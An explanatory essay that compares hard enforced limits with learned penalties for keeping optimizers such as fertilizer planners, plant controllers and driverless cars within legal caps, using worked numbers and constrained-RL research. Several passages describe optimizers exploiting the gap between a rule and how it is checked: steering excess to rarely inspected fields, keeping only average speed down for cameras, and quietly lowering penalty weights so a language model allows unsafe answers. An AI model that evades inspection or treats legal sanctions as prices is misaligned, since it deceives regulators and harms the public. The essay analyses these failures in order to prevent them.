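# Hard regulatory limits versus learned penalties for keeping autonomous optimizers in bounds

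## Legal limits and the ways to give them to an optimizer

An optimizer is software that chooses its own actions to score as high as possible on a stated goal. Fertilizer planners, power-plant controllers and driverless cars are examples, and all are subject to legal limits, such as caps on nitrogen, chimney emissions and speed. Developers have to give the software these limits, and the two basic ways to do so can produce quite different behaviour.

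For example, a planner might decide how much manure a dairy farm spreads on each field. If the law allows the farm 8,500 kg of manure nitrogen a year, and each further kilogram spread at home would save the farmer €2 in haulage, the developer can keep the planner within the law in two ways. The first is an enforced limit, which makes the planner search only among plans that total 8,500 kg or less, however profitable the others look. The second is to allow any plan but subtract a penalty from its score in proportion to the excess. The rate per kilogram is the penalty weight. At €3 a kilogram, the planner stops at 8,500 kg. At €1, it correctly calculates that each excess kilogram saves more than the penalty, so it keeps going until the farm runs out of manure.

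### The parts of a legal limit

Before choosing between a hard limit and a learned penalty, a developer needs to know what the legal limit is, and a single number rarely specifies it. To code the limit correctly, the developer has to get at least seven parts right: the quantity it restricts, the threshold, the period over which regulators average or add up that quantity, the place the limit covers, the method of measurement, the exceptions, and the sanction.

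Three rules show how much the parts of a legal limit vary. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive of 12 December 1991 concerning the protection of waters* (1991), known as the Nitrates Directive, caps manure on farms in areas at risk of nitrate pollution. Ireland applies it through the Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Good Agricultural Practice for Protection of Waters) Regulations 2025* (2025). The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), known as the Industrial Emissions Directive, covers power stations and waste incinerators. Britain's Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 covers speed limits.

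| Part | Manure on an Irish farm | Sulphur dioxide from a large coal plant | Speed on an English town street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Nitrogen in livestock manure, including what grazing animals drop | Concentration in the waste gas | Speed of the vehicle |
| Threshold | 170 kg per hectare | 150 mg per cubic metre | 30 mph |
| Averaging period | One year | One month, with looser limits for a day and an hour | None; the limit holds at every moment |
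| Place | The whole farm | Each common stack | The stretch of road between the signs |
| Method | Calculation from animal numbers | Continuous measurement | Radar, laser or timed cameras |
| Exceptions | Approved higher limits; some processed manure | Start-up, shut-down, breakdowns, fuel shortages | Police, fire and ambulance vehicles on duty |
| Sanction | A fine of up to €500,000, a year in prison, or both | National penalties, including fines tied to turnover | A fine and penalty points |

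The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Nitrates Directive* (2026) traces the nitrogen limit for manure to a 1989 proposal to cap manure at the output of two dairy cows. Negotiators converted this to kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, at roughly 80 to 90 kg per animal per year, and justified the result as a safeguard against groundwater reaching 50 mg of nitrates per litre. The limit was never meant as the right dose for any crop. A separate requirement, balanced fertilisation, ties the total nitrogen from manure and chemical fertilizer to what the crop needs. A fertilizer planner therefore faces two nitrogen limits, and chemical fertilizer counts towards only the second.

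The limit also applies to the farm as a whole, not to each field. A farm with 50 eligible hectares may use 50 × 170 = 8,500 kg. It could put 250 kg per hectare on a ten-hectare field and 150 kg per hectare on the other forty and still total 8,500 kg. That plan would meet the manure limit, though it might break the crop-based rules. A planner that enforced 170 kg per hectare on every field would reject lawful plans. The Irish rules count only the eligible area, which excludes farm roads, yards, woods and ponds, among other things. If the planner's map shows two hectares of woodland as pasture, its cap is 340 kg too high.

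The Nitrates Directive lets countries calculate a farm's nitrogen from animal numbers instead of measuring it, and the Irish regulations prescribe standard tables for the calculation. Dairy herds fall into bands according to their milk deliveries over three years, and a farmer who does not send in the records by 15 May is placed in the highest band by default. Missing paperwork can therefore worsen the farm's legal position without any change in the soil, so the planner could not determine compliance from soil measurements alone, even perfect ones.

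Whoever maintains the planner also has to keep up with exceptions and changes to the standard limit. Countries can obtain a derogation, an approved departure from the limit, and according to the European Commission these have typically allowed 220 to 250 kg per hectare. Derogations are common in some places, covering a third of the farmed land in two Cork river catchments (Cadogan, 2026, *One-third of farmed land in two Cork catchments under derogation*). An amendment of February 2026 also lets countries authorise up to 80 kg more per hectare from certain kinds of processed manure. By October there was a draft to extend this to some liquid digestates, the nutrient-rich liquid left over from biogas production, according to *EU proposes easing nitrate fertiliser rules, raising stakes in water pollution debate* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

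The Nitrates Directive binds governments and leaves fines for farmers to national law. Irish courts can impose the maximum penalty in the table only after conviction on indictment, the procedure for serious cases. Summary conviction carries a smaller fine, up to three months in prison, or both. Sargent (2026) reported in *Hundreds of farms penalised as Ireland battles to retain its nitrates derogation* that Ireland had imposed financial penalties on more than 550 derogation farms since the start of 2024 for breaching water-protection rules.

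The emission standard allows more variation over time. For newer coal plants, the 2010 text limits sulphur dioxide to 400 mg per cubic metre between 50 and 100 MW of thermal input, 200 mg up to 300 MW, and 150 mg above that, with a higher figure for some boiler types. The trade publication Pollution Solutions lists three tests for compliance. No monthly average may exceed the limit, no daily average may exceed 110% of it, and 95% of the hourly averages in a year must stay within 200% of it. For a plant above 300 MW, this means 150 mg over a month, 165 mg over a day and 300 mg in 95% of hours. If the plant runs 8,000 hours a year, 400 hours can exceed 300 mg, provided the daily and monthly averages stay within their limits. Before comparing readings with the limit, operators also subtract an allowance for measurement error, which for sulphur dioxide can be as much as 20% of the limit.

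These limits apply to normal operation. If the gas-cleaning equipment breaks down, an operator in the European Union has 24 hours to restore it before having to cut back, close down or switch to a cleaner fuel, with at most 120 hours of uncleaned operation in any twelve months. A serious shortage of low-sulphur fuel can suspend the sulphur dioxide limit for up to six months. But under the revised rules, the maximum fine for a company's most serious infringements should be at least 3% of its annual EU turnover, according to a European Parliament summary.

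A speed limit is mostly simple by comparison, but the measurement can still differ from the rule. Average-speed cameras time a car between two points, so a driver who briefly exceeds the limit and then slows down may break the law undetected. An optimizer that learned only from these cameras' fines would learn to keep its average speed down rather than to stay within the limit at all times.

### Learning from reward

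Some optimizers work out a new plan each time from a model of the farm or plant. Others learn by trial and error, mainly through reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the customary symbols *s* for a state, *a* for an action, *r* for a reward and π for a policy.

The state is the information the optimizer has when it must act. For the fertilizer planner, that might be the date, the crop, the soil test and the amount of slurry in the tank. It should also include the nitrogen spread so far this year, which is needed to work out how close the farm is to an annual cap. The action is what the optimizer does next, such as spreading 40 kg per hectare on one field. The reward is a number the optimizer receives afterwards, perhaps the value of the extra grass minus the cost of the work. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

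Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over time. The usual target is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the subscripts count steps and γ, the discount factor, is typically a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. This detail can quietly weaken a penalty. Suppose each step is a day, γ is 0.99, and the developer charges for excess nitrogen only at the end of the year. A kilogram spread 300 days earlier then carries 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of the intended penalty. The developer believes the weight is €3 and the planner, in March, is training against something like 15 cents.

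Training mostly takes place in a simulator, because a learner has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. Deployment begins when the finished policy starts to control a real farm, plant or car. Developers often stop the learning at that point, and the policy no longer uses the reward. The penalty is part of the reward, so it then cannot correct the policy in a state unlike any it met in training. An enforced limit can keep working after deployment, because it is separate from the reward.

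### Where the limit can sit

There are four main places to put a limit:

- A fixed penalty sits in the reward, at a weight the developer chooses before training begins.
- A multiplier is also a penalty weight, but the training procedure raises it while the optimizer exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is slack.
- An action filter sits between the policy and the world, checks each proposed action, and blocks or changes any that would break the limit.
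- The equipment itself can carry the limit, as when a valve or a speed governor makes an action physically unavailable whatever the software requests.

A budget has the same form as a legal cap, and research on planning under budgets includes several of these options. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints*, Fard and Yuan (2025) built a learning planner for sewer maintenance. They found that earlier learning planners frequently ignored the budget or handled it only indirectly, through rewards for keeping costs down. Most of the methods that give each pipe or road section its own learner used Lagrangian penalties (penalties with multipliers). Fard and Yuan's planner has two levels. The upper level sets each year's spending within bounds that keep the whole plan within budget, and the lower level ranks the sewers for repair.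 A linear program, a standard method for optimizing under exact constraints, then adjusts the selection so that its cost fits the budget.

That last step acts as an action filter. The learned part can propose anything, and the output will still be within budget, at least if the cost estimates are right. Fard and Yuan also explain that a shared budget is awkward for a learner because an expensive repair on one sewer leaves less money for the others, so the planner cannot treat each sewer as a separate problem. A farm-wide nitrogen cap links fields in the same way.

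European Union law requires waste incinerators to have a mechanical limit, an automatic system that prevents waste from entering the furnace until the gas reaches the required temperature, normally 850 °C, and whenever the temperature later drops below it. The system must also stop the feed when continuous measurements show emissions over a limit because the gas-cleaning equipment has failed. The feed stays shut even if a controller rewarded for every tonne burned keeps signalling for more waste. But because the system responds to emissions that are already too high, it prevents feeding during a failure, not the exceedance itself.

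Developers can combine these methods. A governor that caps a car's speed at 70 mph won't keep it within the limit on a 30 mph street, so the car also needs a filter or a well-trained policy.

### Absolute in law and absolute in software

A limit can be called "hard" because the law allows no exceptions or because the optimizer cannot choose to exceed it, and arguments about hard limits often confuse the two. Either can be true without the other. For an ordinary driver, the 30 mph limit has practically no lawful exceptions, but a developer can train a driverless car to weigh a penalty for speeding against arriving late. Such a car will sometimes break the law. The law lets a plant exceed the sulphur dioxide limit for some hours, but a developer can still install a filter that blocks anything above 150 mg at any moment. The plant then never exceeds the limit, even when the law allows it, which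 reduces output but makes compliance easy to check.

Mistakes in the other direction are just as possible. Put a planner with an enforced limit of 170 kg on a farm with a derogation to 220 kg, and it will reject lawful plans every year. Replace the enforced limit with a penalty that starts at 170 kg, and the planner will pay for manure that the farm is entitled to spread. Neither fault has anything to do with the choice between barring and charging. The developer copied the wrong threshold. (Whether a fine turns a prohibition into a price is a further legal question, and the existence of a fine does not answer it.)

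A flexible rule can also be enforced exactly as written, including its averages, but this requires planning ahead. Suppose the coal plant has averaged 160 mg over the first twenty days of a thirty-day month, which the daily test permits. To finish at 150 mg, it must average 130 mg over the last ten days if it runs the same hours each day. If its equipment cannot get below 140 mg, the lowest monthly average it can reach is about 153 mg. Shutting down does not help, because the average covers only the hours the plant runs and would stay at 160 mg. The planning had to happen earlier in the month, and a filter that checked only the daily limit would have allowed all twenty days.

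## When a penalty has the same effect as a limit

The manure planner's penalty worked only when it exceeded €2 a kilogram, the amount the farmer saved on haulage. This saving is the cap's shadow price, the gain the optimizer would make if the law allowed one more unit. Once the penalty weight exceeds the shadow price, a penalty on the excess leads to the same plan as an enforced limit. Mathematicians proved this long ago, but under conditions that learning optimizers often fail to meet.

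### A wheat field with a nitrogen cap

Every kilogram of manure saved the same amount. Fertilizer on a crop has diminishing returns, so the shadow price depends on where the cap sits. Suppose a planner chooses the nitrogen rate *N*, in kilograms per hectare, for a field of wheat with this yield:

yield = 4000 + 40*N* − 0.08*N*² kg per hectare

Wheat sells at €0.20 a kilogram, nitrogen costs €1 a kilogram, and the cap is 180 kg per hectare. The profit per hectare, in euros, is then

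0.20 × (4000 + 40*N* − 0.08*N*²) − *N* = 800 + 7*N* − 0.016*N*²

and one more kilogram of nitrogen adds 7 − 0.032*N*. Without a cap, the planner would add nitrogen until this gain fell to zero, at about 219 kg. At 180 kg the gain is 7 − 5.76 = €1.24, which is the shadow price of the cap.

Suppose a penalty replaces the cap, and the planner is charged for every kilogram above 180. At a weight of €1 per kilogram, the first excess kilogram still gains 24 cents after the penalty, so the planner goes over and stops at 187.5 kg. The breach earns €8.40 and costs €7.50 in penalties. At €2 per kilogram, the first excess kilogram loses 76 cents and each later one loses more, so the planner stays at 180 kg, as it would under an enforced limit. Raising the weight to €300 would change nothing, because the planner already avoids the penalty at €2.

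The weight has to exceed the value of the first kilogram over the cap, which is the most valuable one. A developer who looks at the average instead can easily set the weight too low. Going from 180 to 219 kg earns the farm about €24, or 62 cents a kilogram, so €1 might seem ample.

The shadow price also depends on the price of wheat. If wheat rises to €0.30, an extra kilogram of nitrogen adds 11 − 0.048*N* euros, and the shadow price becomes €2.36. The €2 weight is then too low to keep the planner within the cap, and it again spreads 187.5 kg, even though the cap and the penalty haven't changed. The table gives the nitrogen rate the planner chooses at each price.

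| How the planner treats the cap | Wheat at €0.20 | Wheat at €0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 218.8 kg | 229.2 kg |
| €1 per excess kg | 187.5 kg | 208.3 kg |
| €2 per excess kg | 180 kg | 187.5 kg |
| €3 per excess kg | 180 kg | 180 kg |
| €1 times the square of the excess | 180.6 kg | 181.2 kg |
| Enforced limit | 180 kg | 180 kg |

A developer can estimate a shadow price from trial runs. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) did this in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* for the comfort requirement of a building-heating controller. They estimated a shadow price of about 0.15, compared with a penalty weight of 0.6. Such an estimate is reliable only under conditions like those of the trial runs.

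### Why a finite weight is enough

The wheat result is a case of a general theorem with a short proof. The optimizer's score is *f*, the restricted quantity is *g* and the limit is *b*. The best plan that meets the limit is *x\**, the shadow price there is λ, and κ is a penalty weight larger than λ. Let *x* be any plan that breaks the limit.

1. With the penalty, it scores *f*(*x*) − κ(*g*(*x*) − *b*).
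2. The excess is positive and κ is larger than λ, so this is less than *f*(*x*) − λ(*g*(*x*) − *b*).
3. That second amount is at most *f*(*x\**). If the optimizer pays the shadow price for its whole excess, no unlawful plan beats the best lawful one.

So every unlawful plan scores below *x\**, which incurs no penalty. Lawful plans keep their original scores, and the optimizer chooses the best of them.

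The wheat example illustrates the third step. At 219 kg, the farm earns €1,565.60 a hectare. A penalty of €1.24 on each of the 38.75 kilograms above the cap reduces that to €1,517.60, which is less than the €1,541.60 the farm earns at the cap.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves the theorem under three conditions. The score must be concave, which for the wheat field means diminishing returns. The restricted quantity must be convex, so that mixing two lawful plans always gives another lawful plan. At least one plan must meet the limit with room to spare. These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) assumes the inequality in the third step for all plans and gets the same result without concavity. It also covers several limits at once, in which case each limit needs a weight above its own shadow price. If a farm has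 a manure cap and a separate cap on total nitrogen, a heavy penalty on manure does not make up for a light one on total nitrogen.

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the theorem to learning optimizers and requires only that the weight be at least as large as the shadow price. That condition is slightly too weak. If the weight equals the shadow price, which is €2 a kilogram for the manure planner, the planner scores equally well whether it keeps to its cap or exceeds it by any amount.

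### Why squaring the excess leaves a violation

Developers often make the penalty proportional to the square of the excess over the limit. A squared penalty is smooth, which suits gradient-based training, and it penalizes large breaches much more than small ones. But if the optimizer would gain by exceeding the limit, it will always exceed it somewhat under a squared penalty.

The reason is that a squared penalty charges almost nothing for the first sliver of excess. If the penalty is *k* times the square of the excess *e*, the next bit of excess costs 2*ke* per kilogram, which is zero at the cap. The gain there is €1.24 per kilogram. The planner therefore always crosses the cap, and continues until the two are equal:

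1.24 − 0.032*e* = 2*ke*, so *e* = 1.24 / (0.032 + 2*k*)

The excess is 0.61 kg when *k* is 1, 0.06 kg when *k* is 10, and 0.006 kg when *k* is 100, but no finite *k* brings it to zero.

Abbasov (2026), in *The Unified Separation Condition*, describes the difference between proportional and squared penalties geometrically. A proportional penalty has a kink at the limit, where its slope jumps from zero to the full weight, so a finite weight can be enough to outweigh the optimizer's gain from the first unit of violation. A squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, so it typically restores exact compliance only as its weight goes to infinity. Very large weights also make the score change much more steeply in some directions than in others, which makes the best point hard to find with standard methods. Abbasov credits the mathematicians Eremin and Zangwill with the idea of an exact penalty,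 which gives the constrained solution at a finite weight.

Still, the squared penalty can keep the excess smaller. At a wheat price of €0.30, the planner with *k* at 1 exceeds the cap by 1.15 kg, while the planner with the €2 proportional penalty exceeds it by 7.5 kg. The proportional penalty has the same effect as the limit until the shadow price rises above it, after which the excess can be large. The squared penalty always allows a small excess, but a developer who knows roughly how large it will be can absorb it by starting the penalty slightly below the legal limit.

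Even a proportional penalty can fail, depending on how the developer writes the limit. "The excess must be zero" and "the square of the excess must be zero" allow the same plans, but a penalty proportional to the second expression is a squared penalty. Mathematicians rule out such cases with regularity conditions called constraint qualifications. Abbasov's version requires the measure of violation to rise at some minimum rate as soon as a plan leaves the lawful region. According to *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026), without such a condition the necessary weight may grow without bound, or the penalty may create false optima outside the lawful region, where a search can get stuck.

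### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers of neural networks should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They give three reasons: the penalized problem may have a different solution from the constrained one, tuning the weights takes a lot of work, and a penalty makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing.

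Ramirez and colleagues criticize only penalties that add the restricted quantity itself to the objective at a fixed weight. They exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only violations. For the wheat field, the criticized approach means charging for every kilogram of nitrogen, and the 180 kg limit does not appear in the objective. A charge of €1.24 per kilogram gives 180 kg, but €1 gives 187.5 kg and €2 gives about 156 kg. Exactly one weight therefore gives 180 kg, whereas a penalty on the excess does so at any weight above €1.24.

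If returns do not diminish, a penalty on the whole quantity may have no correct weight. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57), subject to sin *x* ≤ ε, where ε is a limit between 0 and 1. As *x* grows, cos *x* falls and sin *x* rises, so the best choice is the largest *x* the limit allows. For ε = 0.5, this is arcsin 0.5, or about 0.524, where cos *x* is about 0.866. The shadow price there is ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.577.

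The penalized version is to minimize

cos *x* + *c* sin *x*

for some fixed weight *c*. Its second derivative, −cos *x* − *c* sin *x*, is negative inside the range. The curve is therefore an arch, and the lowest point of an arch is at one of its ends. At *x* = 0 the value is 1, and at *x* = π/2 it is *c*. That leaves three cases:

- If *c* is below 1, the optimizer picks π/2. There sin *x* is 1, twice the limit.
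- If *c* is above 1, it picks 0. There sin *x* is 0, so it leaves the whole allowance unused and gets the worst possible value of the objective.
- If *c* is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

No weight leads to 0.524. Even setting *c* to the true shadow price of 0.577 fails, because the correct answer is then at the top of the arch, which is the worst choice in the range. Ramirez and colleagues explain that fixed weights can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, roughly the parts that a straight edge laid against the curve would touch. A developer would have to know the curve near the limit to tell whether the limit falls on such a part, and that already means solving the constrained problem.

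A penalty on the excess alone does better on the same example. Suppose the penalty is κ for each unit by which sin *x* exceeds 0.5. Lawful choices incur no penalty, so the best of them still has the value 0.866. Above the limit the curve is again an arch, and its far end has the value 0.5κ. The best lawful choice is therefore optimal once κ exceeds about 1.73. An exact penalty exists even here, but the necessary weight is three times the shadow price. In a problem without diminishing returns, a large violation can gain much more per unit than the first unit of excess does.

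Training can also get stuck at the far end. Near π/2, sin *x* is almost flat, so a small step back towards the limit hardly reduces the penalty but worsens cos *x*. A learner that starts there and improves by small steps will stay there, whatever the weight. The theorem describes the best solution, but training may not find it.

The jump from one extreme to the other also affects learning optimizers with a budget for violations. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the best policy within the budget takes a risky action 10% of the time. If a penalty for failure is used instead, the best policy takes the risk every time when the penalty is below 10 and never when it is above 10. At exactly 10, all frequencies score the same, so the reward doesn't favor 10% over any other frequency.

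### Tuning costs and quiet relaxation

Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to tune a penalty so that a small network would learn to recognize handwritten digits using at most half of its connections. They searched for the penalty weight by bisection, repeatedly trying a value between one that was too low and one that was too high. In the successful run, the network used 50.5% of its connections, within their tolerance of one percentage point.

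This experiment is less persuasive for a legal limit than it looks. A network that uses 50.5% of its connections violates a 50% cap. The search had already found compliant networks, including one at the second penalty weight it tried, which used 25.3% of the connections. That network had a training accuracy of 99.97%, against 99.99% for the final one. If going well below the cap reduces accuracy this little, a developer who only needs to comply can choose a large penalty weight and stop searching.

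The drawback was larger in a second experiment, where a simple classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or higher. The most accurate classifier that met the target was 74% accurate. With a multiplier instead of a fixed weight, the classifier settled at the 70% target for 15 of 20 settings, with an accuracy of 84%. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight. The average overshot the target because the penalty also rewarded probability beyond 70%. A penalty on the shortfall alone falls to zero at the target, so a large weight would not have pushed the average past it.

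Penalties on the excess also need tuning, though the problem is milder. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, report that penalty methods for learning optimizers need careful tuning and often large weights, and otherwise produce either lasting violations or overcautious policies. Although the theorem sets no upper limit on the weight, a weight can be too large in training, because the learner gets only noisy samples of the reward and a rare, enormous penalty can keep it from learning anything else.

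The argument that penalties can be relaxed quietly is about accountability. If a planner has an enforced limit of 180 kg of nitrogen, a developer who wants to allow 190 has to write 190, and an inspector can find it. If the planner instead has a penalty on all nitrogen, the developer can get the same result by lowering the penalty, which looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. Slightly lowering the penalty's weight makes the model somewhat more helpful but allows a few unsafe answers, and no document records that trade-off.

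A penalty on the excess is somewhat easier to audit, since the number 180 appears in it. But the inspector would also need to know the shadow price to tell whether the penalty is large enough to keep the optimizer within 180. In the wheat example, the requirement weakened when the price of wheat rose, even though nobody had edited it. This seems the strongest of the three reasons, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the problem or on the skill of the person tuning.

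### When violations are rare and profitable

In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) argues more broadly that, in some common settings, no finite penalty can guarantee that the best-scoring policy respects a hard limit, and supports this with a small counterexample. SARC is a design for software agents that act through tools, such as purchasing agents. It puts legal rules in separate checks outside the reward.

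An agent chooses between a safe action, which earns nothing, and a risky one. The risky action earns *G* with probability 1 − ε and causes a violation with probability ε, at a penalty of *M*. Its expected reward is

(1 − ε)*G* − ε*M*

which is positive whenever ε is below *G*/(*G* + *M*). If *G* is €1,000 and *M* is €500,000, the agent takes any risk smaller than about 1 in 500. For every finite *M*, Besanson concludes, there is an ε small enough to make the risky action worthwhile.

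The algebra is right, but the argument depends on Besanson fixing the penalty first and picking the probability afterwards. A developer who knows the probability can set the penalty to suit it, and any *M* above *G*(1 − ε)/ε makes the risky action a loss on average. For a gain of €1,000 and a risk of 1 in 1,000, that means a penalty above €999,000. The counterexample therefore proves only that no single penalty works in every setting, whereas the proposition states that there is a setting in which every penalty fails. Besanson adds that the counterexample leaves open whether some reward function could represent the limit.

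Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty always has the same effect as a limit when the results of actions are predictable and failure, once unavoidable, arrives within a bounded time. Raising the penalty further does not make the policy worse at its task. But the size needed can be surprising. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses reward until it reaches the far end, but gains reward while falling off. By their formula, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and about 39 if it takes three, because the optimizer discounts later events.

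*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) has a similar formula for an optimizer that pays a penalty *C* at every step after a failure. If the reward per step lies between *r*_min and *r*_max, and an unsafe action leads to failure within *H* steps, it is enough that

*C* > (*r*_max − *r*_min)/γ^*H* − *r*_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty *C* must exceed about 0.11 if failure comes within 10 steps, and about 19 if failure can take up to 300 steps.

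*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a penalty for cases where the effects of actions are partly random, as in Besanson's example. The penalty is large enough that the best policy minimizes the probability of failure. It is finite as long as the optimizer's choices affect that probability, but it grows without bound as their effect approaches zero. In Besanson's example, the two actions' probabilities of failure differ by ε, so halving ε roughly doubles the necessary penalty.

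The stronger form of Besanson's claim can still be true if the optimizer can choose how much risk to take. Suppose it can pick any violation probability ε and earns €1,000 × √ε. Cutting the risk a hundredfold then cuts the gain only tenfold, so the gain per unit of risk grows as the risk shrinks. The shadow price at zero risk is infinite, so every finite penalty leaves some risk. If the gain were €1,000 × ε, any penalty above €1,000 would remove the risk entirely. So besides violations being rare and profitable, the claim requires either that one penalty cover settings with ever smaller risks, or that gains shrink more slowly than the risks that produce them.

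An enforced limit requires less information than a penalty. A developer can block the risky action knowing only that its violation probability isn't zero, but setting the penalty requires knowing how small that probability might be, which is hard to measure for rare events. However, Besanson's enforced version also needs at least one available action with no risk of a violation. Otherwise, requiring zero probability blocks every action.

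Rare violations are even harder to prevent when the optimizer has to learn from experience. An optimizer that tries an action with a 1-in-1,000 risk 500 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing a violation, in which case it learns nothing from even a correct penalty. Large penalties also slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an optimizer to cross a small grid without stepping in lava, and found that it took longer to settle on a policy when the penalty was larger. Massiani and colleagues warn that their proof no longer applies when a neural network estimates the value of each situation, because changing the estimate for unsafe situations can alter the estimates for safe ones. They leave open whether a finite penalty is enough in that case.

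### Requirements that are really preferences

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty can be more accurate than a hard limit for soft preferences and for stand-in measures with no clear threshold. In such cases a hard limit would set a sharper cutoff than anyone believes in. They also accept that fixed penalties are simple to build and often good enough, though not when compliance is mandatory.

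Suppose the wheat farmer would like to stay below 150 kg to protect a stream, though no law requires it, and values the harm from each kilogram above that at €1.50. A penalty of €1.50 per kilogram leads the planner to spread about 172 kg. Enforcing a limit of 150 kg instead would cost the farm about €40 a hectare in profit, to avoid harm that the farmer values at about €33. The shadow price at 150 kg is €2.20 per kilogram, more than the farmer is willing to pay, so a penalty below the shadow price is correct here.

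The weight in this case means something outside the software, because it records what the farmer would give up. A weight chosen to hold a legal cap has no such meaning, and only needs to be large enough. (Whether a legal fine can supply a weight of the first kind depends on what the fine is for.)

The farmer can include the preference in the score and also enforce the legal cap. With wheat at €0.20, the preference keeps the planner to 172 kg, which is below the cap. At €0.30, the planner would spread 198 kg under the preference alone, but the cap holds it to 180 kg.

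## Whether a fine is a price for breaking the rule

A developer who writes a legal limit into the reward as a penalty has to choose the penalty's weight. The legal fine is the obvious candidate because it is public, already stated in money, and set by legislators rather than the developer.

The argument for treating a fine as a price is that the law sets a consequence for exceeding the limit, the operator pays it, and the payment compensates society for the harm. An optimizer that exceeds the limit whenever the gain is larger than the fine would therefore wrong nobody. Economists similarly argue that a supplier with a better offer may break a contract and pay damages, as long as the damages leave the customer no worse off. For most public limits, though, each premise is doubtful, and even the size of the fine is less clear than it looks.

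### The expected fine

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Someone considering an offence compares the gain with the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

In the wheat field, exceeding the nitrogen cap gains about €24 a hectare. If inspectors catch 2% of such breaches, a fixed fine has to exceed 24 / 0.02 = €1,200 a hectare before the breach loses money on average. For a 50-hectare farm, that means a fine of €60,000 to deter a gain of €1,200. The necessary fine also rises with the price of wheat:

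| Chance of detection | Fine needed per hectare, wheat at €0.20 | Fine needed per hectare, wheat at €0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €24 | €58 |
| 10% | €240 | €580 |
| 2% | €1,200 | €2,900 |
| 0.5% | €4,800 | €11,600 |

A fixed fine also stays the same however far the planner exceeds the cap, so once the planner exceeds it at all, it spreads 219 kg. A fine per excess kilogram avoids this, but at a 2% chance of detection it has to exceed €62 a kilogram to keep the planner within the cap. At €50, the expected fine is €1 a kilogram and the planner spreads 187.5 kg, just as it did with a penalty weight of €1.

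The instruction "use the legal fine" is therefore ambiguous. If the fine is €500 a hectare, the planner keeps to the cap when the developer subtracts €500 for every breach, but breaks it every year when the developer subtracts the expected fine of €10. Subtracting the expected fine copies the incentives of a farmer who cares only about money. A learner would pick up the same incentives by itself if its reward contained only the fines that inspectors imposed. It would gain as much from halving the chance of detection as from halving the fine, so it might put the excess on fields that inspectors rarely visit.

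Becker pointed out that authorities can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more, since inspections are expensive and fines are cheap to collect. People who dislike risk may fear a small chance of a ruinous fine more than a certain loss of the same average amount, but an optimizer that maximizes expected reward treats a 2% chance of losing €1,200 the same as a certain loss of €24.

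### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defines a price as a payment for doing something the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something it forbids. A parking meter fee is therefore a price, while a ticket for blocking a bus stop is a sanction, even if the ticket is smaller than the fee.

Cooter argued that lawmakers should use prices when they can measure the harm from an activity but don't know how much of the activity is best. They can charge for the harm and leave the amount to the people who pay. Sanctions suit the opposite case, in which officials know roughly what conduct they want but can't put an accurate figure on the harm. (Martin Weitzman's comparison of charges and caps concerns a related choice, made when costs are uncertain.)

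An error in the amount also matters more for a price than for a sanction. If a price is 20% too low, people do somewhat too much of the activity. A sanction creates a jump in cost at the legal line, so most people stay on the lawful side and a 20% error changes little. Similarly, a small error in a penalty weight changes little when the weight is comfortably above the shadow price. A sanction is meant to be large enough to deter people, not to measure harm, so its size gives developers a poor estimate of the harm.

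Cooter noted that sanctions typically increase when the offence is deliberate or repeated, whereas a price doesn't depend on the buyer's state of mind. By this test, the penalties for exceeding the manure and emissions limits are sanctions. Farmers can be imprisoned, which a penalty weight can't represent as a payment, and plant operators can be fined based on their turnover.

Company law also suggests that paying a fine is not simply another way to comply, because some of its rules would make little sense if it were. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that American company directors breach their duty of good faith if they intentionally cause their company to break the law. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, though they regard this as an extreme remedy.

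Using the fine as a price could also create a problem for the developer by turning an accidental breach into a deliberate one, for which the sanction may be heavier. A farmer who spreads too much by mistake has some excuse, but a planner with a penalty weight equal to the expected fine exceeds the cap by design, and the weight in its code is a written record of that decision.

Some fines work much like prices in practice. If a fine is flat, never rises for repeat offenders and carries no stigma, a company can budget for it as it budgets for fuel. The conduct is still unlawful, even if the company treats the fine as an ordinary expense.

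### Who pays, and for what harm

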